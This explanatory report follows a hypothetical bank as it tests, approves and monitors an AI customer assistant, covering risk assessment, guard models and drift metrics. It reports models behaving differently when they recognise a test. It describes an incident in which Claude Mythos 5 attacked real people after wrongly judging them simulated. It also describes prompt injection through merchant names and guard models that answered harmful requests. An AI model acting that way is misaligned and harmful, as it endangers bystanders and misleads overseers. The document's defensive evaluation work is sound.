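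A model may suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's audit looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that recognising a test had shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the behaviour changed. Without that estimate, nobody knows whether to adjust the test results up or down.

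*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This contradicts the natural assumption that models behave better when they know someone is watching.

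The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to matter most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. Presumably a warning in a tool's output looks much like an injected instruction, so a model that is screening for injected instructions ignores it.

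Hsu and Arnesen then tested this explanation with an experiment. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This makes the explanation fairly convincing for this one test. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and other models or risks might show the opposite pattern.

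A failure in a test still deserves attention even if the model thought the situation was artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In repeated simulations, it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A good test result is therefore also weaker evidence than it used to be.

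Testers can make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes starting from anonymised real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. Even then, a new model may notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, Infobae reports. An account that belongs to "Test User 4" and contains three payments of exactly $100 is obviously fake, so the bank should give its invented customers plausible spending histories, with merchants' names in the same untidy format as real card records and balances that add up.

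### What a model's results are still good for

A poor result can rule a model out before the bank spends money building anything. Gray Swan's prompt injection attacks succeeded against the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. That rate would be reason enough to reject the model for an assistant that reads strangers' emails and acts on them without any other check, though it would matter much less for an assistant that can't act.

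Results for models also help to compare candidates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, although it acknowledges that recognition can bias results in either direction. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Phi was judged the safest both with and without documents, but Qwen ranked third of the five without documents and last when the documents contained the answer or related material. The bank could use model-level scores to choose three candidates, but it should test all three with its own documents before picking one.

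The third use is deciding what to test more thoroughly. If a model's published results get much worse in long conversations, the bank should spend more of its testing budget on long conversations. Even when a published result is good, the bank should still run the corresponding test on the application.

### The bank's dispute tool

Suppose the bank's chosen model follows hidden instructions in 20% of attempts on a public benchmark (an invented figure). The effect on disputes depends on what the model can do.

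In a careless design, the model can open a dispute itself, and the only safeguard is a written instruction to wait for the customer's confirmation. An attack that gets the model to ignore that instruction will succeed. The bank should therefore expect a serious failure rate, though not necessarily 20%, because merchants' names are short and leave less room for an attack than the emails and web pages in a benchmark.

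In the bank's design, the model can only propose a dispute, and the customer must tap the confirmation button to open it. Even a model that followed every hidden instruction could not open a dispute by itself. But it might propose disputing the wrong payment, and a customer in a hurry might tap the button without reading. The confirmation screen should therefore take the merchant, date and amount from the bank's records, not from the model's text.

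The bank can find out which part provides the protection by running its 40 prompt injection scenarios on three versions of the assistant. These results are invented.

| Version | Scenarios that led to an unconfirmed dispute |
|---|---|
| The model can open disputes, with no instruction to wait | 14 of 40 |
| The model can open disputes, but has an instruction to wait | 6 of 40 |
| The complete assistant, with the confirmation button | 0 of 40 |

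The instruction helps here, but the bank relies mainly on the button. If the app team later removes the button, the bank should expect something like the second result, not the third. The bank should also run the scenarios in Spanish if customers can write in Spanish, because the instruction may work less well in Spanish, while the button should work the same in any language.

If the second version had also scored 0, the third result would be little evidence about the button, because no attack would have reached it. An engineer should therefore bypass the model and send the dispute software a request without a confirmation. The software should reject it every time.

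## How do the results lead to a decision, and do the tools improve it?

The bank now has test results for its model and its assistant, and has to decide whether customers may use the assistant. It can't decide from the scores alone, because it also has to consider how much harm each failure could do and which controls would stop it. Launching with a 3% attack success rate might be tolerable if the worst outcome is an unwanted dispute, but reckless if the assistant could issue refunds.

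### The risk and control self-assessment

Many organisations use a *risk and control self-assessment*, in which the people responsible for an activity rate its risks, examine the controls and rate the risk that remains. Cassagnol and Hind place it straight after the questionnaires in IBM's process and recommend examining each risk individually. They treat test results as extra evidence for the ratings. The ratings form a risk profile of the model, which can help an organisation decide which kinds of use to approve, such as summarising or classifying documents.

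The bank could assess the risk that a hidden instruction leads to an unconfirmed dispute as follows:

1. Staff rate the inherent risk by imagining the assistant without controls. The version that could open disputes with no instruction to wait failed in 14 of 40 scenarios, so the likelihood is high.
2. They list every control that could prevent the harm or limit it.
3. They judge how well each control works. A control can fail because its design is wrong, or because a good design doesn't operate as intended.
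4. They rate the residual risk, counting only the controls that they have reason to trust.
5. They compare the residual risk with a limit that the risk committee set before the tests.
6. The committee approves the use, restricts it, asks for further mitigation or rejects it.

The third step takes the most work. This table shows how the bank might judge four controls. The evidence is invented.

| Control | What it should do | Evidence | Judgement |
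|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation button | Stop any dispute that the customer hasn't confirmed | The software rejected every direct request without a confirmation, and no attack succeeded in 40 scenarios | Strong |
| Written instruction to wait | Make the model ask first | Attacks still succeeded in 6 of 40 scenarios without the button | Weak |
| Staff investigation | Catch a false dispute before money moves | Nobody has checked how many false disputes staff catch | Unknown |
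| Limit on disputes per customer | Contain a large attack | Engineers set the limit but never tried to exceed it | Unknown |

The bank should give no credit for the last two controls until somebody tests them. It should also be careful about adding up the credit for separate controls. If a filter and the model both miss the same cleverly worded message, the second control adds no protection against it.

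#### The decision

Suppose the dispute risk is within the bank's limit, but about 1% of the assistant's answers about fees were false and the bank had decided to accept only 0.1%. The good result for disputes doesn't make up for the false fee answers, because the two failures harm different customers.

The committee could reject the assistant, or restrict it to opening disputes and have people answer questions about fees. It could also ask for mitigation, such as showing the relevant line of the fee schedule beside each answer. About 100 customers a month would get a false answer, and the bank accepts at most ten being misled, so at least 90% of them would have to notice that the fee schedule contradicts the answer. The bank can test this by showing volunteers some wrong answers beside the correct line. If only 60% notice, about 40 customers a month would still be misled, so the mitigation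 wouldn't be enough.

Executives sometimes accept a risk above the limit, perhaps because a competitor has already launched a similar product. The record should then give their reason and when the exception expires. The application's tier can also determine who may sign, as it does at NVIDIA.

The bank can record these decisions in a *risk register*, a list that typically gives each risk's owner, rating and planned response. An unsigned model file would be one entry. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) explains how to use registers to bring cybersecurity risks to the attention of people who manage an organisation's other risks.

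### How the Unified Control Framework links risks, laws and controls

A self-assessment is only as good as its list of controls. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), in *The Unified Control Framework*, offer a ready-made list of 42. All three work for Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. Their framework has three linked parts:

- a taxonomy of 15 risk types, divided into 50 scenarios
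- a library of policy requirements, which restate legal duties in simpler language
- the 42 controls, each with guidance on how to carry it out and what evidence to keep

The links let an organisation use one piece of work for several purposes. For example, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation. The framework links this duty to a control called "Establish AI system documentation framework". The same control helps satisfy Colorado's AI Act and an international management standard, and the framework lists it as a remedy for risks such as an opaque system architecture.

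Eisenberg and colleagues began with more than 100 controls, at least one for each risk, and merged those that overlapped until 41 remained. The controls address an average of 4.1 scenarios each, and adversarial testing addresses the most, at eight. They then compared the list with Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, and found controls for 13 of its 14 requirements. No control covered the duty to disclose algorithmic discrimination after discovering it, so they added a 42nd control for responding to incidents in general.

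The controls are deliberately abstract, so each organisation has to turn them into tasks that somebody can check. For a company that uses software to screen job applicants in New York City, a fairness control means calculating whether the software disadvantages particular groups, because a city law requires that calculation. For the bank assistant, the same control could mean comparing its answers to customers who write standard English with its answers to those who write non-standard English.

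The framework is useful for making the list, but it doesn't help much with judging how well the controls work. Eisenberg and colleagues assume that each control reduces the risk it is linked to by more than a negligible amount, and acknowledge that they don't measure how much. Some of the links look doubtful. They credit documentation with reducing overreliance, but a well-kept technical file won't stop a customer from trusting a wrong fee. Adversarial testing makes the assistant safer only if somebody fixes the problems it finds. A bank could therefore carry out all 42 controls and still have a high residual risk.

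They also warn that using the framework doesn't guarantee legal compliance, and recommend independent assessment.

### Two calculations for prompt injection

The bank could rate the prompt injection risk on a *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood against impact, or estimate the loss in money. All the inputs below are invented.

On a five-point matrix, staff rate the inherent likelihood and the impact as 4 each, and multiply them to get 16. They decide that the confirmation button cuts the likelihood to 2, so the residual score is 8. If the bank's limit is 9, the assistant passes.

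This is quick, but the 8 is hard to interpret. A drop from 16 to 8 doesn't show that the risk has halved. If each level of likelihood means "ten times as often as the level below", going from 4 to 2 cuts the likelihood a hundredfold. The decision also depends on a single judgement. If a more cautious colleague rated the remaining likelihood as 3, the score would be 12 and the assistant would fail.

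The calculation in money uses an *expected loss*, the average loss per year:

expected loss = attacks per year × success rate × cost per success

Suppose the bank expects 1,000 attacks a year on a version without the button, 3% of them succeed, and each success costs $2,000 in staff time and compensation. The expected loss is $60,000 a year. The 3% is an estimate from 100 test messages, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 8.5%, so the expected loss could be between about $20,000 and $170,000.

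The test supplies only the success rate. The bank has to estimate the number of attacks from records of similar fraud, or guess, and get the cost of each successful attack from the department that handles disputes. If the number of attacks could be between 300 and 3,000 and the cost between $500 and $5,000, the range for the estimated loss widens to between $1,500 and about $1.3 million. The ends of that range are unlikely, since every input would have to be at its extreme. Testing another thousand messages would narrow the range for the success rate but not for the other two inputs.

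Suppose the engineers add the button, rerun the 100 messages and see no failures. The interval for the failure rate is 0% to 3.7%, which gives an expected loss of up to $74,000. This range overlaps with the old version's, so the result alone doesn't show that the button has brought the loss below $60,000. The engineers' direct attempts to bypass the button are better evidence.

The loss in a very bad year can also be far above the average. If somebody posts a working message on a forum, nearly all of the 1,000 attacks might succeed, at a cost of about $2 million. The bank should therefore set one limit for the average loss and another for the loss in the worst year it considers plausible.

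### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Organisations used risk matrices for terrorism, road building and climate change long before they used them for AI. Cox observed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that national and international standards had encouraged their spread, but that little research had rigorously checked whether they improved decisions.

Cox also analysed the mathematics of risk matrices and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The following invented example shows how that can happen at the bank, on a matrix where each level is ten times the previous one.

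| Risk | Events a year | Cost of each | Expected loss | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong fee | 10,000 | $10 | $100,000 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Payments shown to the wrong customer | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The matrix multiplies the scores, so it ranks the second risk higher even though its expected loss is only a tenth as large. When each level stands for a tenfold increase, adding the scores would rank the risks correctly.

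Cox found that matrices do worst when frequent events are mild and rare events are severe, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many real risks follow that pattern. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the theory for project managers, who often assume that the colours on a matrix reflect a numerical ranking. The colours do so only if the matrix meets certain conditions, one of which is that every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of hazards from leaking fuel and adds cases from real use. The team that wrote it was developing a quantitative alternative.

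#### Replies to Cox

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices mainly as an aid to meetings. He says they prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and help a group set reasonably consistent priorities in the time available. He concedes that inexperienced or biased people can use them to produce misleading ratings.

In another article, Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings within the scope of their studies, but argues that the critics study matrices in isolation from the information people bring to them. Talbot compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't show how people use the drug. This is a fair point about how often the errors matter in practice, but good information doesn't correct the arithmetic. In the example above, the bank knew the exact number and cost of both events and still ranked them in the wrong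 order.

Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, suggests spending less time deciding whether to score a likelihood as 3 or 4 and more time mapping how an accident could happen and checking the controls that matter most. This seems the best advice for the bank, because its dispute risk depends almost entirely on one button.

A matrix is still a reasonable way to sort fifty risks in an afternoon, provided the bank writes down what each level means, such as "100 to 1,000 times a year". When the bank has a test result and a rough cost estimate, it should use those numbers to decide. But the resulting dollar figure can be misleading if the committee forgets that two of the three inputs behind it were estimates.

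### Mitigating a risk and testing again

If a risk is above the limit, the bank can change the model, add a filter or redesign the application. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that retraining a model and distributing the new weights may be too slow to keep up with new threats. They therefore recommend several layers of controls that an organisation can update quickly.

The engineers should retest with fresh inputs. If three messages got through and the engineers add them to a filter, rerunning the same 100 messages will show no failures, even if slightly reworded versions would still get through. From the start, the bank could hide a third of its attack messages from the engineers and use them only for the retest. It will need new hidden messages for the next round, because the engineers will have learned from the results. The old messages are still worth running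 to check that a fixed problem hasn't returned.

#### Changing the model

Scale AI published before-and-after results for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on Fortress, the benchmark that pairs harmful and harmless requests. The company trained the model on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts, then on examples of reasoning. The table shows scores with the model's thinking trace on and off, and lower scores are better.

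| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score, thinking on | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Risk score, thinking off | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Over-refusal, thinking on | 8.0% | 12.5% |

The first stage of training cut the risk score with thinking on from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. The later stages reduced it further, but also made the model refuse roughly 22 more of the 500 harmless requests. Scale AI found no drop in accuracy on a graduate-level science test. That is reassuring about general ability, but it doesn't show whether the model still explains card fees well, so the bank would have to repeat its own test of ordinary questions.

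The thinking setting mattered even more than the extra training. The model without that training had a lower risk score with thinking on than the trained model had with thinking off. An organisation that paid for the training and then turned thinking off to save money would have a worse score than it started with.

In a second project, Scale AI trained another Nemotron model to decline *profiling*, such as guessing which job candidates are foreign-born. The test had 260 profiling requests, each with a lawful version of the same task. After training, the model declined 59% of the profiling requests, up from 8%, and still completed 99.8% of the lawful tasks. The training took 27 hours of graphics processor time and cost about $186.

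Scale AI left two areas, tenant screening and enforcement, out of the training data. The model declined 54% of profiling requests in those areas, which is good evidence that it had learned more than its training examples. It still carried out about four in ten profiling requests overall, so a lender would need another control.

#### Adding a filter

A guard model can block harmful messages without changing the main model, but the check delays every message. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guard models on 7,232 prompts. It reports recall (the share of unsafe prompts that a guard catches) and specificity (the share of safe prompts that it lets through) separately, and advises buyers to favour whichever error harms their product less. A social platform may tolerate a few misses to avoid annoying its users, whereas a medical tool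 may accept many false alarms to catch more unsafe prompts.

False alarms can outnumber real attacks even with a good filter. Suppose the bank's customers send 100,000 messages a month and 200 of them are attacks. A filter with 90% recall and 98% specificity would catch 180 attacks and block about 2,000 harmless messages. Some of those would come from customers trying to report fraud. The bank could reduce the harm by sending blocked customers to a human agent, if it has enough agents.

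The comparison covers only what users type. It doesn't show how well a guard would catch an abusive reply or an instruction hidden in a merchant's name, so the bank should test its chosen filter inside the assistant.

### When sellers help to write the tests

Scale AI built the training data, did the training and wrote both tests. This overlap doesn't make the results false, but a company that creates both the training data and the tests may, even unintentionally, train the model for those particular tests. Similarly, a model developer benefits from tests of what its models do well, and a company that sells safeguards benefits from tests that reveal the problems its product fixes.

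Artificial Analysis lists 24 supporting partners for the Microsoft and NVIDIA taxonomy, including model developers such as Reflection and NAVER and security companies such as CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer. The list names no bank, hospital or consumer group. Industry partners also identified the harms that the Safety Index covers first. Weapons and child abuse are obvious places to start, so that choice shows little sign of bias. The bigger danger is that the tests could leave out customers' problems, such as a wrong fee or a mistaken dispute, because these may not seem urgent to companies that sell models and security.

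Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* says NVIDIA may benefit from promoting open models, whose success could keep its hardware and software at the centre of the industry. NVIDIA also has an interest in Hugging Face, which it expects to buy for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Hugging Face contributes to Model Risk Bench and hosts many of the models that people might test with it.

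Anyone can inspect Model Risk Bench or propose changes to the taxonomy, which makes it hard to hide a flawed scoring rule. This openness helps much less with missing tests, because somebody has to notice the gap, write the test and persuade the maintainers to accept it.

Another reply is that outsiders run some of the tests. Artificial Analysis compared guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guard models were among those tested. It describes the analysis as independent. It ran each model according to the developer's documentation and published all the prompts it used, so a sceptical buyer with enough computing power could repeat most of the comparison. Artificial Analysis had to write the safety policy itself for some models, including IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma, and a different policy might have changed their scores.

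The most persuasive reply is that partners have published bad results for NVIDIA. Gray Swan developed benchmarks with the company and still published the 94.3% result for its Nemotron model, the worst in the comparison for prompt injection. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. This is good evidence that NVIDIA didn't suppress the results, but the other conflict remains because Gray Swan sells AI security and alarming results can help it attract customers.

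According to Fakti.bg, Gray Swan's Nick Winter argues that the field needs evidence people can verify and challenge. But Gray Swan's own private questions make that difficult. Scale AI's Fortress uses both public and private prompts as a compromise. If a model does much better on the public prompts than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public set.

The bank can base its decision on its own tests, so it doesn't need to settle whether any of these companies is biased. It should be most suspicious when a supplier uses its own test to recommend its own product, and should ask someone who won't profit from the sale to repeat the test.

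### Do the tools improve decisions?

A tool improves decisions if the organisations that use it release fewer harmful applications, or reject fewer good ones, than they would without it. Studies of these tools mostly measure other things that are easier to assess.

The study of RiskRAG, the tool that borrows risks from similar models, comes closest to showing that a tool improves decisions, because its reports helped developers and designers explain their choice of model. A better explanation may lead to a better choice, but the researchers didn't check how the chosen models did in use. The small user study of PASTA, the legal checking tool, looked at how people worked with it. Visits to the online version of Risk Atlas Nexus show interest in the tool, but not whether it changed anyone's decision.

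The Unified Control Framework has had even less testing by potential users. Eisenberg et al. interviewed six colleagues about the risks and seven people about the guidance. They describe the validation as based mainly on interviews with colleagues, and they did not systematically survey practitioners at other companies. They leave evidence on whether the controls work to future research, and suggest linking the framework to databases of AI incidents.

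Even a good tool may not change how organisations test. Credo AI says that most organisations lack the skills to run tests for their own use and rely on general benchmarks instead, though it expects this to change. It gives no data and sells help with the problem, but the claim is plausible. The bank's two tests needed a copy of its systems, hundreds of correct answers and outside attackers, and a smaller company might not manage any of these. That company would have a well-organised list of risks with a general benchmark score beside each one, which could make a committee more confident without making the application safer.

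None of these studies compares the later harm from applications approved with a tool to the harm from those approved without one, so they provide no outcome evidence that the tools improve decisions. If 5% of applications caused a serious incident each year and a tool halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 applications approved with the tool and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

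A single bank could run a smaller experiment. It could write descriptions of ten imaginary applications, hide a serious flaw in five of them, and ask several committees to decide which to approve. Half of the committees would get the tool's output and half would work as they do now. If the committees with the output caught more of the flaws without rejecting more of the sound applications, the bank would have a reason to keep using the tool.

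## How is a system monitored after release?

If the bank gets the assistant's false fee answers below the limit and releases it, the test results will immediately start to go out of date. Customers will ask questions that the tests didn't cover, the fee schedule will change, and attackers will have months to experiment instead of being limited to 15 tries.

How to monitor AI is less settled than how to test it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), drew on 87 papers and three workshops with staff from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Participants said that monitoring has no trusted standards and that it is often unclear what to measure. One also found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The bank should write that plan before release, because an alarm is nearly useless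 if nobody knows how to respond.

### Turning each risk into an alarm

For each risk on its list, the bank needs a *signal*, something it can observe that suggests the harm has happened. It also needs a rule for how many conversations to check, a level that triggers an alarm, a person who must respond, and a planned response. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Risk | Signal | What the bank checks | Alarm level | Who responds | Planned response |
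|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | An answer contradicts the current fee schedule | 200 random fee answers a week, and every complaint about a fee | Two false answers in a week's sample | Head of card products | Send fee questions to staff, fix the cause and compensate customers |
| Disclosure of personal data | A reply includes a payment that isn't in the customer's own records | Every reply, using code | One | Privacy officer | Switch off the transaction lookup and tell the customers affected |
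| Prompt injection | A dispute has no recorded confirmation | Every dispute, using code | One | On-call engineer | Switch off the dispute tool and save the conversation |
| Unequal treatment | Customers who write non-standard English get fewer correct answers | 300 conversations from each group a month | A gap of five percentage points | Head of customer service | Find the questions responsible and add them to the tests |

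A single unconfirmed dispute triggers an alarm because it means the confirmation button has failed. False fee answers trigger an alarm only when a weekly sample of 200 contains two or more, because the bank accepts a rate of 0.1% and one false answer may be due to chance. At that rate, the alarm would go off unnecessarily in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate rose to 1%, it would go off in about 60% of weeks, so the bank would usually find out within two weeks. By then, about 50 customers would have received a false answer.

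NIST's Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Comparing a plan with these categories can reveal gaps. For example, the bank's table has nothing on operations. The bank should decide in advance whether the assistant will stop answering or continue without protection if the guard model crashes.

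The table also leaves out human factors, meaning how people interact with the system. If the bank shows the fee schedule beside each answer, it relies on customers to notice contradictions, and they may stop checking once they trust the assistant. Workshop participants raised human factors relatively more often than they appeared in the published literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

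### Logs, complaints and human review

Most of these checks depend on logs. For each conversation, the bank should record the customer's message, the passages the assistant retrieved, any lookup or dispute, the reply, and the guard model's verdict. It should also record which versions of the model, instructions and documents were in use. Otherwise, an engineer who finds a wrong fee in an old conversation can't tell whether the model invented it or copied it from a page that somebody has since corrected.

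The logs also create a privacy risk. People may tell a bank's assistant about a divorce, an illness or their debts, and some will type in a full card number. Removing names isn't enough to protect them. One of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed warns that timestamps and details of what a system did could identify its user.

The bank can remove card numbers before it saves a conversation, restrict who can read the logs, and delete the full text after a fixed period, keeping only counts. Ninety days is probably the best period for this assistant. Thirty would be better for privacy, but a customer may not notice a wrong fee until the next monthly statement, when the full text would already be deleted. Sending the logs to an outside monitoring service would defeat much of the purpose of running the model in-house.

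Staff should grade a random sample of conversations without seeing the judge model's verdict, because people tend to agree with a verdict they have already read. A random sample works well for common problems, such as confusing answers, but will usually miss rare ones.

Complaints can reveal harms that the bank never thought to look for. But they are slow to arrive, and they undercount false answers because a customer who believes a wrong answer about a fee has no reason to complain. Call-centre staff may also record the problem as a "fee query" without mentioning the assistant. An easy fix would be to add a box to the complaint form for recording that the assistant was involved.

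When the bank confirms a failure, it should write an incident report on what happened, how many customers it affected, which versions were running and which control failed. The engineers should then add the case to the tests. Incidents at other organisations can also help. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that each public incident database uses its own criteria. Counts from different databases are therefore hard to compare.

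### Measuring drift

*Drift* is a change over time in inputs, outputs or performance compared with a reference period. Banks have long used the *population stability index* (PSI) to check whether the people applying for loans still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. The bank can use the same index for its customers' questions. It sorts conversations into categories and compares each category's share now with its share in the reference period:

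PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(cᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the category's share in the reference period, cᵢ is its current share, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum of the results for all categories. No category's result can be negative, so a rise in one can't cancel out a fall in another. This table shows an invented example.

| Topic | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
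| Fees | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| Card terms | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Disputes | 15% | 30% | 0.104 |
| Other | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and more than 0.25 a large one. The 0.20 here is moderate, and about half of it comes from disputes. The cause may be fraud at a popular shop, or a new version of the assistant that suggests disputes too readily. The index doesn't show which, so somebody has to read some of the conversations.

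The rule of thumb ignores the size of the sample. With four topics and only 50 conversations in each period, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.12 on average. The formula also fails if a category is empty in one of the periods, as would happen when the first customers write in Spanish. Analysts often merge categories to avoid this, but merging can hide a new category, which may be what the bank most needs to know about.

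#### Why stable inputs don't prove safe outputs

An outdated help page wouldn't change the PSI, because customers would keep asking the same questions in the same proportions even while the assistant quoted the old fee for cash withdrawals every time.

Attacks are also too rare to affect the PSI noticeably. Ten harmful conversations out of 10,000 would change a topic's share by at most 0.1 percentage points and add far less than 0.001 to the PSI. But launching a travel card could push the PSI above 0.25 even if every answer were correct.

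The bank should therefore track outputs as well, including the share of customers transferred to staff and the number of disputes per thousand conversations. It should also rerun a fixed set of questions from its fee test every week and keep the correct answers up to date. Changes in what customers ask can't affect the results of this test. If the set includes a question about cash withdrawals, the test would reveal the outdated help page within a week.

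### GAF-Guard: monitoring for the risks of one use

The bank's staff wrote the monitoring table by hand. Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues (2025), in *GAF-Guard*, present an IBM system that automates much of this work. It builds on Risk Atlas Nexus and divides the job among several *agents*, which here are small programs that mostly use a language model for one task each:

1. One agent drafts answers to a questionnaire about the use and another lists the risks they suggest, much as in IBM's earlier Usage Governance Advisor.
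2. The user corrects the answers or the risks. If only the answers change, the second agent works out the risks again.
3. A drift agent invents example prompts, some that belong to the use and some that don't.
4. After release, Granite Guardian checks prompts and replies for the selected risks. A drift monitor checks whether each prompt belongs to the stated use.
5. If either check finds a problem, an incident agent sends a notification.

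The user's corrections are especially important because GAF-Guard monitors only for the risks on the list. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that the system may not find every risk, and any it misses could go unmonitored if nobody reviews the list.

"Drift" has a narrower meaning here than in the PSI. GAF-Guard looks for prompts that have strayed from the application's purpose, so a request for a poem would count as drift for the bank assistant, but a doubling in the number of disputes would not. It could also miss an attack if a customer asks about a payment and the merchant's name contains a hidden instruction, because the customer's question is still relevant.

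#### The two tests

Tirupathi and colleagues tested four ways of detecting off-topic prompts, using invented prompts for a software development application:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A judge model scores relevance against a written standard, and the system averages recent scores | 86% |
| A model classifies prompts after seeing examples generated for this use | 83% |
| A model classifies prompts after seeing fixed examples | 66% |
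| A model answers without examples | It called every prompt relevant |

Examples written for the specific use clearly helped, which supports the main idea behind GAF-Guard. But the paper doesn't report how many prompts it used, and invented off-topic prompts are probably easier to recognise than real ones. An accuracy of 86% would mean about 1,400 mistakes in 10,000 prompts. Averaging recent scores hides many of these mistakes, but it can also hide a single off-topic prompt.

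For the other test, they recorded ten runs of the workflow on a customer complaints application. A judge model compared each run with a correct version that people had prepared. The chance that the system succeeds k times in a row, called *pass^k*, fell from 0.92 for one try to 0.87 for three. This is good consistency, though ten runs is a small sample. The test measured how well the agents carried out the procedure, not what share of harmful conversations GAF-Guard would catch.

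GAF-Guard's monitoring depends largely on Granite Guardian, and Tirupathi and colleagues rely on Granite Guardian's earlier benchmark results. They also note that GAF-Guard doesn't monitor the safeguards. If the bank's output filter stopped working, GAF-Guard might detect the harmful replies, but it has no separate check on the filter.

### How well do guard models handle unfamiliar data?

Granite Guardian's results vary between evaluations. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that versions of it took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a ranking created by researchers at the European Commission. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was in the top three, but the same version came seventh of ten in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025).

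Young compared how well guard models classify 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new prompts, most of which were harmful requests presented as ordinary professional work. Accuracy is the share of prompts, harmful and harmless, that a guard classified correctly. Comparing the two accuracies can mislead because 500 of the published prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. The last two columns, calculated from Young's totals, show the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught. They are ranges because Young doesn't report separate results for the harmless new prompts.

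| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, published | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

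The drop is real for the three guards that did best on published prompts. Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten of the published attacks but only about a third of the new ones. But Llama Guard's apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, since it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set.

Granite Guardian 3.2 5B seems a poor choice, although Young praises it for holding up best on new prompts. It correctly flagged 50% of all harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, so it apparently gave no usable verdict on more than a third of them.

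Young suggests the guards may have been trained on the published prompts, but says the study can't prove it. The new prompts may also just be harder. About a fifth of them involve corporate espionage, which a guard built to catch violence and hate may have no rule against. The margin of error for the new prompts is about eight percentage points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

Two of the guards sometimes answered the harmful request instead of giving a verdict on it. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did this in 11.1% of its responses and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard in 13.6%. A bank that uses a guard model should therefore treat any reply other than a clear verdict as an alarm and never show the guard's text to a customer.

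#### Other tests of guard models

Guard models also miss harmful content in well-known datasets. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 guard models on 79,331 samples from four datasets. The best, a small Qwen guard, had a recall of 84%, so it missed about one harmful sample in six.

Guards can have trouble with unfamiliar rules as well as unfamiliar attacks. Some guards accept a written policy, so the bank might add a rule against investment advice and assume the guard will enforce it. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, found that guards such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma fit too closely to the policies they were trained on and don't adapt well to new ones. The team varied the policies during training, and the resulting one-billion-parameter model matched or beat existing eight-billion-parameter guards on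 policies it hadn't seen. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from training rather than model size.

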